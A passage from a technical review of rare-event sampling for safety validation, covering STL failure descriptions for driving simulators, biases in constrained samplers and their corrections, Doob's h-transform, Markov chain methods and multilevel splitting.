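In LT1, the description nearly explains the failure, since almost every trajectory that satisfies it ends in a collision, but in LT3 only one in six does. The LT3 description still makes collisions 91 times as frequent as in the baseline, which helps a tester who wants examples, but an engineer who read it as the cause of the collisions would be wrong most of the time. Either the outcome depends on disturbances that the description leaves free, or the search missed a better formula. Corso and Kochenderfer's method doesn't show which, although an engineer could compare the failing and safe trajectories that satisfy the description.

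LT1's high failure rate is an estimate of P(E | φ), not of the share of the failure probability that the description covers. We can't calculate that share from the baseline rates in the table either, because the baseline also samples from a changed distribution, so its raw failure rate is not P(E).

The crosswalk rate of 1.0 warrants more caution because the disturbances are continuous and the best descriptions fix some of them at exact values. Each fixed value removes some of the randomness from the run. A description that fixed every disturbance would allow only one trajectory, and its failure rate could only be 0 or 1 because the same disturbances always give the same run. A rate of 1.0 is therefore less impressive for a description with exact values than for one with wide intervals.

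Exact values also make the likelihoods hard to compare. These descriptions have P(φ) = 0, so they can only be compared by the probability density of their trajectories. Density is higher for values near the mean, even when no ordinary run would have so many of them. In the runway problem, for example, a trajectory with all ten gusts at exactly zero has a density about 150 times that of a typical nominal trajectory. Yet the probability that all ten gusts come within 0.001 of zero is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A description that fixes harmless variables at their means can therefore appear more likely than a baseline's failures, where those variables vary naturally, even if it is no more frequent in operation. Replacing each exact value with an interval and reporting P(φ) would give a fairer comparison. The left turn does not have this problem, because its disturbances are discrete.

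The baselines were also simple, so the results do not show whether the search would beat a sampler that adapts to the system under test, such as the one O'Kelly and colleagues trained for highway driving. A complete comparison would also have to count the simulation runs the search uses. If it scores 30,000 formulas on one simulated trajectory each, the LT3 baseline would find about 54 failures in the same number of runs. Sampling from the resulting description would match that total in about 330 more runs, even without counting the failures found during the search. For the left-turn simulator 30,000 runs are trivial, but at 47 seconds a run, as for the commercial truck planner, they would take one machine 16 days.

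The system under test was a rule-based driver from 2020, so its failure rates are not evidence about current driving software. The method does not depend on the driver, but a stronger driver, such as Warner and colleagues' truck planner, gives the search far fewer failures to use. If none of the first 1,000 formulas produces a failure, the score can guide the search only if it also measures how close a safe run came to failing.

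Because the failure set changes with the starting position, each starting position also needs its own search. Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), presents the STL descriptions and a different kind of sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the scene. He found this sampler more efficient than baseline importance sampling, but it becomes harder to use as the number of possible states grows, and it gives no readable description.

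### Later generators that start from a specification

The 2020 method finds the formula by search. Most later work on temporal logic and driving scenarios starts with an existing formula and generates scenarios that satisfy it. These formulas also tend to describe where the vehicles go, so checking them requires the complete motion of the scene instead of a list of disturbances.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for traffic rules written in linear temporal logic. Each rule has a precondition, such as "the car is behind a bicycle and later in front of it", and a requirement that applies when the precondition holds, such as keeping a safe distance while passing. A test in which the car never passes the bicycle can't show whether the car follows this rule, so the tests have to meet the precondition.

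Like the 2020 algorithm, STADA breaks a formula into simpler cases that contain no "or". It splits "A or B" into three non-overlapping cases, "A but not B", "B but not A" and "both". It goes through all the cases instead of picking one at random, and builds a graph for each, showing which vehicles must be ahead of, behind or beside each other and when. It uses Scenic to create a starting scene from the graph, then chooses vehicle routes that differ as much as possible from one another.

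The driving software under test controls its own car, so STADA cannot guarantee that a run meets the precondition. It controls the other vehicles to try to meet the precondition, for example by slowing those ahead of the car and speeding up those behind so that they stay close, and checks afterwards whether the precondition held. On the finest of three coverage measures, STADA covered more than twice as many of the ways to meet the preconditions as the best alternative, and matched that alternative's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. Coverage counts every way equally, however rare it is on the road. This suits a tester who wants to miss nothing, but it means the share of failing tests cannot be read as a failure rate.

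Other recent generators use *diffusion models*, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. A model trained on recorded traffic can generate the motion of all the vehicles in a scene, so it replaces a hand-written nominal distribution. To obtain scenes that satisfy an STL formula, an earlier method by Zhong and colleagues nudges the scene after each denoising step in the direction that increases the formula's robustness.

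Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, adjust the starting noise instead. In the type of diffusion model they build on, the starting noise completely determines the finished scene. Their method, STRELGen, generates a scene, measures its robustness, calculates how a small change in the noise would affect that robustness, and adjusts the noise accordingly. It repeats these steps until the scene satisfies the formula, without retraining the model.

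They also replace STL with a logic that has operators for space as well as time. In STL, stating that no two of 20 vehicles ever come within 2 m of each other requires a separate comparison for each of the 190 pairs. The spatial logic treats the scene as a network of road users and can express the same condition with one "everywhere" operator. Bonin and colleagues add node types, so a formula can, for instance, refer only to pedestrians.

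They aim to keep the scenes plausible under the learned model, which is a weaker requirement than producing them in the right proportions. Exact conditioning would draw the starting noise from its normal distribution, restricted to noise that leads to a satisfying scene. When a condition is rare, most such draws satisfy it only narrowly, as with the runway gusts above 0.09. An optimiser that maximizes robustness pushes scenes further past the boundary, so it tends to produce more extreme scenes than the model would by chance. Bonin and colleagues note that such methods need careful regularization, meaning a penalty for unusual noise, to keep the scenes realistic.

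*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when a generator controls both the attacking vehicle and the vehicle under test. One part of the formula may require the attacker to cut in dangerously while another requires the tested vehicle to stay safe. An optimiser that works on both parts together can satisfy the safety part by moving the attacker away, which cancels the attack. It can also let the attacker chase a vehicle that is already braking.

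Their solution is to let each part of the formula change the motion of only one vehicle. The generator first plans the cut-in against a vehicle that doesn't react. It then fixes the attacker's path and plans the tested vehicle's response, which may depend on the attacker only once the attack begins. In one example on a US highway, the tested vehicle keeps its original motion until the attack begins, then brakes at 2.8 m/s². This planned response shows that a competent driver could have avoided the crash. Corso and Kochenderfer's search doesn't require that such a response exist, so some of the failures it finds could be collisions that no driver could prevent.

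A language model drafts the formula from a written description, and a program checks that the formula follows the rules about which vehicle may move and when. The generator then changes a diffusion model's scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula, and a signal temporal logic (STL) monitor accepts or rejects the result. On two public traffic datasets, this method produced valid scenarios at a rate 0.14 higher than a guided method tuned separately for each type of scenario. It produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the data could represent.

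The monitor's check resembles the test in rejection sampling, but it comes after the change, so the accepted scenarios do not follow the diffusion model's distribution conditioned on the formula. If a single runway gust had to be at least 0.09, for example, the smallest change would move nearly every draw to exactly 0.09. That may be acceptable for generating training data or hard tests, the uses Zeng and colleagues have in mind. Learned planners failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the original ones, and further training on the generated ones reduced a planner's failure rate in critical situations. The size of that reduction depended on how much following distance one part of the formula required in the planned response, not on which generator produced the scenarios.

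## How constrained samples can differ from the exact conditional distribution

A constrained sampler can produce only trajectories that satisfy φ and still produce them in the wrong proportions. The exact target, p(x | x ∈ φ), keeps the nominal odds between any two trajectories that satisfy φ. Constrained samplers usually distort those odds in one of two ways. Some choose between different ways of satisfying φ without regard to how likely each one is. Others force an event late in the trajectory but draw the earlier steps without accounting for it.

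### Choosing between alternatives

Suppose φ is "A or B", where A has nominal probability 0.01, B has 0.00001, and the two never happen together. Among trajectories that satisfy φ, B should make up 0.00001/0.01001, or about 0.1%. If a sampler picks A or B with equal probability, then samples correctly within that event, B turns up about 500 times in 1,000 draws instead of about once. The sampler's total variation distance from the exact conditional distribution is 0.499.

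The proportions also depend on how the formula is written. In the left turn, the comparison x ≤ −1 allows a medium or a major slowdown, and a sampler that treats it as a single bound draws them at their nominal odds, 91% to 9%. The formula "x = −1.5 or x = −3" means the same thing, but a sampler that chooses evenly between the two sides of the "or" draws each slowdown 50% of the time. With an even choice at each "or", "(A or B) or C" gives C half the draws, while "A or (B or C)" gives it a quarter. A genetic search produces formulas with varied nesting, so it can score equivalent formulas differently.

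With "eventually", the alternatives can overlap. Take ten independent steps, each with probability r of some event, and let φ require the event at least once. The sampler picks one of the ten steps at random, forces the event there, and draws the other nine from their nominal distribution. It can produce a trajectory with k events in k ways, one for each step it might have picked. Each way has probability 1/10 · p(x)/r, so

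q(x) = k · p(x) / (10r)

The exact distribution is p(x)/P(φ), without the factor k. Compared with single-event trajectories, those with three events therefore come up three times as often as they should. For r = 0.1, the shares are:

| Events in the trajectory | Exact share | Share with one forced step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 17.2% |
| 4 or more | 2.0% | 5.3% |

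Only the single-event trajectories are sampled too rarely, so the total variation distance is the gap in the first row, 0.21. For r = 0.001, 99.6% of satisfying trajectories have just one event, and the distance is about 0.0045. With ten independent steps, the distance does not exceed about 0.21 for any r. The distortion is therefore largest where the tester hardly needs a constrained sampler, since rejection sampling takes about 1.5 draws on average at r = 0.1, compared with about 100 at r = 0.001.

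Rarity limits the error less when events cluster, as they do when a driver who brakes hard keeps braking. Suppose half the satisfying trajectories have one event and the other half have an event at all ten steps. A sampler that forces an event at a random step, and draws the other steps correctly given that event, produces ten-event trajectories in 10 of every 11 draws. The distance is 0.41, however rare φ is.

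### Forcing a late event

The second distortion can arise even when φ contains no alternatives. Let x₁ = 1 with probability 0.1, and let x₂ = 1 with probability 0.5 if x₁ = 1 and 0.01 otherwise. For example, x₁ = 1 could mean that the other driver is distracted, and x₂ = 1 that that driver runs a red light. The description φ requires x₂ = 1.

The nominal probability of φ is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. Distracted drivers account for 0.05 of that, so a driver who runs the light is distracted with probability 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. If a sampler draws x₁ from its nominal distribution and then sets x₂ to 1, every driver runs the light but only 10% are distracted, so the total variation distance from the exact conditional distribution is about 0.75. A test that makes the crossing car run a red light, as the Scenic experiment did, has this problem unless the driver's other properties match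 those of people who run red lights.

The step-by-step sampler for two correlated gusts made the same error when it drew the first gust without regard to the second. Language models that must produce valid code or database queries are another example. Software blocks every token (a short piece of text) that would make a valid output impossible, and the model chooses among the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/17 under the exact conditional distribution. But the software blocks neither first digit, because either can lead to a valid string, so half the outputs begin with 0. The software then forces four more zeros, which gives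 00000 probability 1/2.

### The 2020 STL sampler

Corso and Kochenderfer's sampler has the first distortion because it chooses among the options for each "or" and "eventually" regardless of how probable each option is.

It avoids the second distortion. If the steps are independent, constraining a later step doesn't change the distribution of earlier ones. If the disturbances follow a Gaussian process, the sampler draws the steps jointly, which accounts for their correlations. The distortion would return if a tester used another correlated model, such as a driver whose mood changes from step to step, and drew each step in turn within its bounds.

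The distortion probably doesn't affect the published failure rates. Most of the winning descriptions use only "always" and "and", so the sampler has no alternatives to choose between. The exception is LT3, whose description requires a turn-signal toggle or a major slowdown at each of the first steps. Each has probability 0.001, and they cannot happen at the same step, so choosing evenly between them is correct. The distortion may still have influenced which descriptions the search selected, since it scored every candidate on samples from the same sampler.

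### Weighting the draws

Importance weights can correct either distortion. For a choice between alternatives, let P_j be the nominal probability of alternative j and α_j the probability that the sampler picks it. The weight of a draw x is

w(x) = 1 / Σ (α_j / P_j)

where the sum covers every alternative that x satisfies. The nominal density p(x) appears in both target and proposal and cancels, as Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, point out. In the example with A and B, a draw from A has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a draw from B has weight 0.00002. The average weight is 0.01001, which is P(φ). The effective sample size is about 50 per 100 draws, because the 50 draws from B count for almost nothing.

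The sum must include the alternatives the sampler did not pick. A tester who weights each draw by P_j/α_j for the chosen alternative alone counts a trajectory once for every alternative it satisfies. The average weight then estimates the sum of the P_j, which is too high whenever alternatives overlap.

The weight of a forced event is its nominal probability when the sampler forced it. Each distracted driver has weight 0.5, and each attentive driver has weight 0.01. In 100 draws with 10 distracted drivers, the weights add up to 5.9, and the distracted drivers contribute 5 of this total, or 85%. The weighted proportions are correct, but the effective sample size is 5.9² / (10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.0001), or about 14.

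The loss compounds when a description forces several events. With five independent copies of the two-step example, the effective sample size falls to 0.14⁵ of the number of draws, so about 19,500 weighted draws are equivalent to one exact draw. If the tester simulates every draw, this is far worse than rejection sampling, which needs 1.4 million draws that each take little compute, but only one simulation.

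The tester can avoid this by using the weights for rejection sampling before running the simulator. In the two-step example, rejection sampling keeps every distracted driver and 2% of the attentive ones. With five copies, it takes about 44,000 draws per accepted trajectory.

### Sampling a union exactly

For a choice between alternatives, the sampler can also draw from the exact distribution directly. The condition "A or B or C" describes a union of sets, and Owen and colleagues trace the standard method back to work on counting problems by Karp and Luby in 1983. The sampler:

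1. picks an alternative j with probability proportional to P_j;
2. draws x from the nominal distribution conditioned on that alternative;
3. counts the number k of alternatives that x satisfies;
4. keeps x with probability 1/k, and otherwise starts again.

Suppose x satisfies k alternatives. The sampler chooses alternative j with probability P_j/ΣP and then draws x with probability p(x)/P_j, so it produces x through each alternative with probability p(x)/ΣP. The total over the k alternatives is k · p(x)/ΣP, and the fourth step removes the factor k. The kept draws therefore follow the target distribution, which is proportional to p(x) over the whole union.

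*Near Neighbor* (Har-Peled and Mahabadi, 2019) proves this for finite sets with equally likely elements. The paper's goal is a search program that returns a random item similar to a query. Standard programs store items in overlapping groups and are more likely to return items that share many groups with the query, the same bias as the one towards trajectories with many events. When there are too many groups to count k exactly, the paper's method estimates k from a random sample of the groups, which makes the result approximately uniform.

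*DNF Counting and Unreliability* (Oveis Gharan, 2026) describes a version without the random decision in the fourth step. This version numbers the alternatives and keeps a draw only if the chosen alternative is the lowest-numbered one that x satisfies. Each trajectory can then be kept under exactly one alternative, so the result is again exact, and the sampler only has to check the alternatives numbered lower than the chosen one.

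Both versions keep a share P(φ)/ΣP of their draws, where ΣP is the sum of the alternatives' probabilities. With m alternatives, this share is at least 1/m. For the ten-step "eventually", it is 99.6% at r = 0.001 and 65% at r = 0.1. Rejection from the nominal distribution keeps a share P(φ), so the union method needs fewer draws exactly when ΣP is less than one. At r = 0.1, ΣP equals one and the two methods are equally efficient. At r = 0.2, rejection keeps 89% of draws and the union method keeps 45%.

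Corso and Kochenderfer's sampler could use this correction with almost no extra computation when steps are independent, because the probability of each set of bounds is then a product of step probabilities. For the formula worked by hand, the corrected sampler would pick the hard speedup once in 44,000 draws instead of once in two, and would keep 98% of its draws.

The runway sampler used a coin flip to choose between landing too far left and too far right. This was correct only because the two sides were equally likely. If each gust had pushed the aircraft right by 0.001 on average, a thirtieth of the gust's standard deviation, about three-quarters of the failures would have been on the right. When failures are rare, a small asymmetry in the disturbances can make one type of failure much more likely than another.

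In a stricter version of the runway problem, the aircraft also fails if it is more than 1 unit off the line at any earlier step. There are now 20 ways to fail, one for each side at each of the ten steps, and they can overlap. The normal distribution gives the probability of each. These probabilities add up to about 5.4 × 10⁻¹³, of which the last step accounts for 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. The true failure probability must lie between those two numbers, so the sampler keeps at least 74% of its draws.

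### Keeping every draw from a union

Owen and colleagues use the same first three steps but keep every draw and give it weight 1/k. Multiplying the average weight by ΣP gives an unbiased estimate of P(φ). The largest weight is at most m times the smallest, which prevents the extreme weights that affect long trajectories. They show that the relative standard error after n draws is at most √((m + 1/m − 2)/(4n)). In the worst case, half the union satisfies a single alternative and the other half satisfies all of them, as in the example with clustered events. Even in that case, the effective sample size for m = 10 is 33 per 100 draws.

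When alternatives overlap heavily, weighting can make much better use of the draws than rejection. In one test, 360 straight boundaries surround a circle, and failure means crossing any of them. The failure probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the probabilities of crossing each boundary add up to about 23 times as much. Rejection, which keeps a draw that crosses k boundaries with probability 1/k, would therefore discard 96% of the draws. But most failures cross a similar number of boundaries, so their weights are similar, and the reported errors correspond to an effective sample size of about 65% of the draws. With 1,000 draws, the typical error was 2.3%, compared with 66% for a widely used package that computes normal probabilities. The package was more accurate when failure was common, the case it was designed for.

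Their main application is the electricity grid. In a model of the Polish network at its winter peak, 326 uncertain power inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the grid fails if any of 5,772 limits on the phase difference between connected points is exceeded. With 10,000 draws, they estimated a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²³ with a relative standard error of 0.24%. Plain simulation would have needed, on average, more than 10²² draws to produce one failure.

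An estimate can be wrong even when its estimated standard error is zero. In a model of the European grid with a very loose limit, none of 10,000 draws broke two limits at once, so all the weights were equal and the estimated standard error was zero. Owen and colleagues point out that draws with two broken limits could still make up as much as 3/n of the total, where n is the number of draws. That would change the estimate by about 0.015%.

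According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), the method requires the size of each set, a way to sample from each set, and a test of whether a draw belongs to the others. The alternatives in an STL formula over independent steps meet all three requirements, but there may be too many to list. A formula that joins 20 conditions with "and", each with three options joined by "or", has 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. The sampler can correct each "or" on its own if the conditions involve separate, independent disturbances, but not if they share disturbances, because the options then interact.

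Sometimes a small number of alternatives accounts for nearly all the probability. Oveis Gharan gives an example from Karger, in which the links of a network fail independently and the tester wants to know the probability that the network splits. A split requires every link across some dividing line to fail, and the number of dividing lines grows exponentially with the number of nodes, n. Plain simulation suffices when splits are fairly common. When they are rare, the n⁴ dividing lines with the fewest links account for nearly all the probability of a split, so the sampler can ignore the others. The same shortcut would work for STL alternatives if the tester could bound the total probability of those left out.

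### Looking ahead

The second distortion arises because the sampler chooses early disturbances without considering how likely they make the later event. To correct it, let s be everything about the trajectory so far that affects what follows, and let h(s) be the nominal probability that the trajectory will still satisfy φ from there. If disturbance x takes the trajectory from s to s′, the sampler should draw it with probability

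q(x | s) = p(x | s) · h(s′) / h(s)

These probabilities add up to one because h(s) is the average of h(s′) over the possible disturbances. In the two-step example, h is 0.059 at the start, 0.5 after x₁ = 1 and 0.01 after x₁ = 0. The rule sets x₁ to 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.5/0.059, or 0.85, and then always sets x₂ to 1. In the five-digit example, a first digit of 0 leads to a valid string with probability 1/16 and a first digit of 1 always does, so the rule starts 1/17 of the strings with 0.

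To see that the whole trajectory has the right distribution, multiply the step probabilities together. Each h in a numerator cancels the one in the next denominator, which leaves

q(x) = p(x) · h(s_N) / h(s₀)

At the start of the run, h(s₀) is P(φ). At the end, h(s_N) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies φ and 0 otherwise, so the product is exactly p(x | x ∈ φ). *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proves this for the failure set E, where h(s) is the probability of failure from state s. The proof assumes that the simulator is deterministic given the disturbances and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past.

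Mathematicians call the rule *Doob's h-transform*, after Joseph Doob. *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) gives it in this step-by-step form. According to *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025), the transform changes the original process as little as possible, and its trajectories match those left after discarding every run that misses the condition. It therefore produces the output of rejection sampling without the rejected draws. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) notes that the transform has the zero-variance property of the ideal importance sampling proposal.

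For the ten-step "eventually", h is easy to calculate. It is 1 once the event has happened, and 1 − (1 − r)ʲ if the event has not happened and j steps remain. At r = 0.001, the sampler makes the event happen at the first step with probability 0.001/0.00996, or about 10%. If the event has not happened after nine steps, the sampler forces it at the tenth. The draws are exact and require no rejection or list of alternatives. Giesy and colleagues' sampler for points outside a box applied the same rule when it put the first of two variables outside with probability 50.3%.

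The look-ahead rule also covers the choice between A and B, which can be treated as the first step of the trajectory. Each option should be chosen in proportion to the total nominal probability of the trajectories it still allows. Choosing by a fair coin omits this weighting, as does sampling the first disturbance without adjustment.

### Why h is hard to compute

Knowing h means knowing P(φ), because h(s₀), its value at the start, equals P(φ). Computing h is easy for a short description over independent steps, but in general it can be as hard as the original problem. Suppose the disturbances are coin flips, and φ joins many requirements with "and", each of the form "flip 1 is heads or flip 3 is tails or flip 7 is heads". Deciding whether any sequence meets all the requirements is called the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. A program that could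 compute h would also solve this problem, because h(s₀) is above zero exactly when such a sequence exists.

Working without h does not avoid the difficulty, because a sampler that is good for every version of the condition can be used to calculate P(φ). For example, the trajectory x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 has nominal probability 0.05 and makes up 85% of exact conditional draws. Its conditional probability is its nominal probability divided by P(φ), so P(φ) = 0.05/0.85 ≈ 0.059. For longer trajectories, the tester estimates one disturbance at a time. The tester uses one batch of draws to measure how often x₁ takes a given value, then fixes x₁ at that value and uses another batch to do the same for x₂, and so on. Multiplying these shares gives the conditional probability of one complete trajectory.

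Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani established this link between sampling and counting in 1986. *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids* (2026) states that, for m two-valued variables, the number of sampler calls needed for counting grows roughly as m³/ε², where ε is the allowed relative error, regardless of how small P(φ) is. A fast sampler for arbitrary conditions could therefore quickly estimate arbitrarily small probabilities. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes approximate counting and almost-uniform sampling as having similar complexity for all problems in which fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) states that an exact counting method gives an exact sampler, but exact counting is often #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose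 solutions a computer can check quickly.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many descriptions that engineers can read are much easier. Failure of a simulated system is difficult for a more practical reason, which is that h depends on how the system under test will react. By the 100/p rule, estimating h to within 10% by plain simulation would require about 100 failures from every state. The left turn has seven possible disturbances at the first step alone, so this would take far more runs than rejection sampling needs to produce one failure.

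If there are few enough states, a program can instead start from the failures and work backwards. Corso and colleagues divide position and speed into 15 levels each, which, with the lane and turn signal, gives 900 states per vehicle. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. Even with two vehicles, dividing position and speed into levels introduces error. With the exact h, every run from a state that can lead to failure would fail, but only 16.7% of their runs did, compared with 0.8% under the nominal distribution.

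Formulas for h are also uncommon outside driving. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) notes that physicists rarely have one, because h solves an equation that involves the whole future of the original process. Samplers therefore often approximate h and correct the result with importance weights. *Efficient importance sampling for binary contingency tables* (2009) does this for tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals, where known mathematical results suggest a good approximation.

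Small errors in the substitute can accumulate over a long run. If each of 100 steps multiplies the weight by an independent factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the effective sample size is 1/1.01¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the draws. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it falls to 0.02%.

The same problem arises in language models. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) observes that exact conditioning requires weighting each token by the model's probability of eventually completing a valid output. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict that probability from the state of the software that checks the grammar. On average, this brought the output four to five times closer to the exact distribution than blocking invalid tokens alone, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They trained the small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar,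 each labelled as valid or invalid. This works only if a reasonable share of unconstrained outputs is valid. If one output in a million met the condition, all 1,000 examples would almost certainly be invalid, and the small model would have no valid examples to learn from.

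## Sampling failures when the failure region is unknown

Ordinary runs of a good system almost never fail, but they show how close each run came to failing. Two cars that pass 3 m apart were nearer to a collision than two that pass 30 m apart, and STL robustness gives a similar measure for other specifications. When membership in the failure set E can only be checked by running the simulator, samplers can use such a measure to move from ordinary runs towards failures. These samplers don't need a description φ, but nearly every step towards failure requires simulator runs.

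### Markov chains and a softened failure condition

The simplest Markov chain sampler makes a small random change to a failing trajectory x and simulates the result, x′. If x′ is also a failure, the chain moves there with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty if that ratio is above one. Otherwise it stays at x and records x again. The sampler uses only this ratio, so it can run without computing P(E). Over a long run, the distribution of recorded trajectories approaches the failure distribution, provided the chain can eventually get from any failure to any other.

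This version needs a failure to start from, and it learns nothing from safe runs because they all have target probability zero. In their 2023 paper, Delecki and colleagues soften the condition. The simulator returns a distance to failure Δ, which is zero for a failing run, and the chain samples from a density proportional to

p(x) · e^(−Δ²/(2ε))

The parameter ε controls how far from failure a run can be before its density becomes negligible. All failures have Δ = 0, so softening does not change their relative probabilities. If the tester discards the safe draws, the distribution of the remaining draws converges to the failure distribution as the chain grows.

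The choice of ε involves a trade-off, which is easy to calculate for their toy problem, the standard normal number that fails beyond ±5.

| ε | Share of draws that are failures | Density at 0 relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| 0.01 | 50% | 10⁻⁵³⁷ |

A chain that makes small moves has to pass through 0 to get from one tail to the other. With ε = 1 it can do this, but it almost never draws a failure. Delecki and colleagues found that values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well, but in that range a chain that starts in one tail effectively never leaves it. They therefore run 10 to 30 chains from different starting points.

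Several chains can find both tails, but they don't measure how much probability each tail has. Suppose failure began above +5 and below −5.5. The upper tail would be 15 times as likely as the lower one, but ten chains stuck in each tail would produce equal numbers of failures from both.

Random changes must also be very small when a trajectory contains hundreds of disturbances, or the chain will reject nearly all of them. Delecki and colleagues use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which takes longer steps by following the slope of the density. HMC treats the trajectory as a puck sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high density. Each step gives the puck a random push, follows its motion for a while, and applies an acceptance test that corrects for numerical error. The slope comes from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulator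 and the system under test.

They compared HMC with plain simulation and with Particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that needs no gradients. The table gives the share of draws that were failures.

| System under test | Plain simulation | Particle Gibbs | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced by a neural network | 0.3% | 0.02% | 98% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0.05% | 17% | 78% |
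| Lunar lander with noisy sensors | 0.003% | 0.024% | 16% |

HMC takes longer per draw than plain simulation: on the pendulum, 10,000 draws took 22 minutes with HMC and 2 minutes with plain simulation. Based on the paper's failure rates and running times, HMC still found about 30 times as many failures per minute, which does not match the speedup of 5 to 10 times that the paper reports.

HMC also found more kinds of failure. At the crosswalk, the other methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise, while HMC also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed speed, including some in which the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

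However, the pendulum results suggest that the chains sampled the two directions of fall in the wrong proportions. Among the HMC failures, falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 and falls in the other −28.1. The average over all HMC failures was −24.7, so about two-thirds of them must have been in the less likely direction. Plain simulation found about 30 failures, which are exact draws from the failure distribution, and their average log-likelihood was −18.4. If the average for each direction is the same among these draws, only about a tenth of them were in the less likely direction.

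The method works only if the tester can differentiate the whole simulation. The lander's controller was a lookup table, which has no useful gradient, so Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it and tested the network instead. A failure of the network may not be a failure of the lookup table, so a tester would have to rerun it with the lookup table to check. The lander also had several isolated types of failure, so they used a separate optimiser to find a starting point for each chain.

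### Why six stages cost less than one rare event

Suppose a run fails with probability 10⁻⁶. A tester can set a series of thresholds on the distance to failure so that one run in ten meets the first, one in ten of those meets the second, and so on. The sixth threshold is failure itself. Writing E₁ to E₅ for the sets of runs that meet the first five thresholds, the failure probability is

P(E) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(E | E₅) = 0.1⁶

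With n independent draws, the relative variance of an estimated probability of 0.1 is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. Relative variances approximately add when the estimates are multiplied, so six stages give 54/n. A relative standard error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 5,400 draws per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

| Probability of each stage | Stages | Draws per stage | Total draws |
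|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 3 | 29,700 | 89,100 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

The number of draws grows with the square of the number of stages, because each added stage needs its own draws and increases the number needed at every other stage. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each take 72,900 draws, 2.25 times as many as for 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation needs 1,000 times as many draws for 10⁻⁹ as it does for 10⁻⁶.

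The calculation assumes that the tester can draw from each stage's conditional distribution. *Multilevel splitting* does this as follows:

1. Draw n trajectories from the nominal distribution and simulate them.
2. Set the next threshold so that about a tenth of them meet it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are n trajectories again.
4. Move each copy with a Markov chain that rejects any change that no longer meets the threshold.
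5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The survivors in step 2 already have the right distribution, for the same reason that rejection sampling is exact, but there are too few of them. Copying them restores the number, and the chain makes the copies differ. If each copy requires ten chain moves, the 32,400 draws take about 275,000 simulator runs, still far below 100 million.

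In the runway problem, where failure has probability 4 × 10⁻¹³, the score would be the distance between the landing point and the centre line. The first three thresholds would be 0.23, 0.36 and 0.45 units, and the thirteenth would be the failure limit of 1. Estimating the failure probability with a 10% error would take about 142,000 draws.

The final trajectories follow the failure distribution only in the limit of many trajectories and long chains. If the chains are too short, most of the final failures will be near-copies of a few trajectories that passed the early thresholds, and the actual errors will be larger than the calculated ones. The thresholds can also eliminate a type of failure early if its trajectories look safe until just before they fail.

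### Sampling violations of an STL requirement

Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, use STL robustness as the score and choose thresholds that about half the trajectories meet. Their chain needs neither gradients nor a step size. From the current disturbances w₀, it draws a new set w₁ from the nominal distribution and considers the ellipse

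w(θ) = w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ

If the disturbances are normal with mean zero, moving around this ellipse preserves their distribution because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Each step of the chain therefore only requires sampling an angle uniformly from those where the trajectory meets the current threshold.

For a linear system with normal noise and linear comparisons in the formula, a simple equation gives the angles at which each comparison crosses the threshold. The robustness of the whole formula can cross the threshold only at these angles. The sampler therefore checks the segments between them and doesn't have to list every way to violate the formula, a number that can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

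For a black-box simulator, the sampler has to search the ellipse by running simulations. One version fits a smooth curve to the robustness at a few angles. Another, which takes less computation, assumes robustness cannot change faster than some rate M. It picks an angle at random and simulates it. If the trajectory misses the threshold by 0.4 and M is 2 per radian, no angle within 0.2 radians can meet the threshold. The sampler removes that interval and picks again from the remaining angles.

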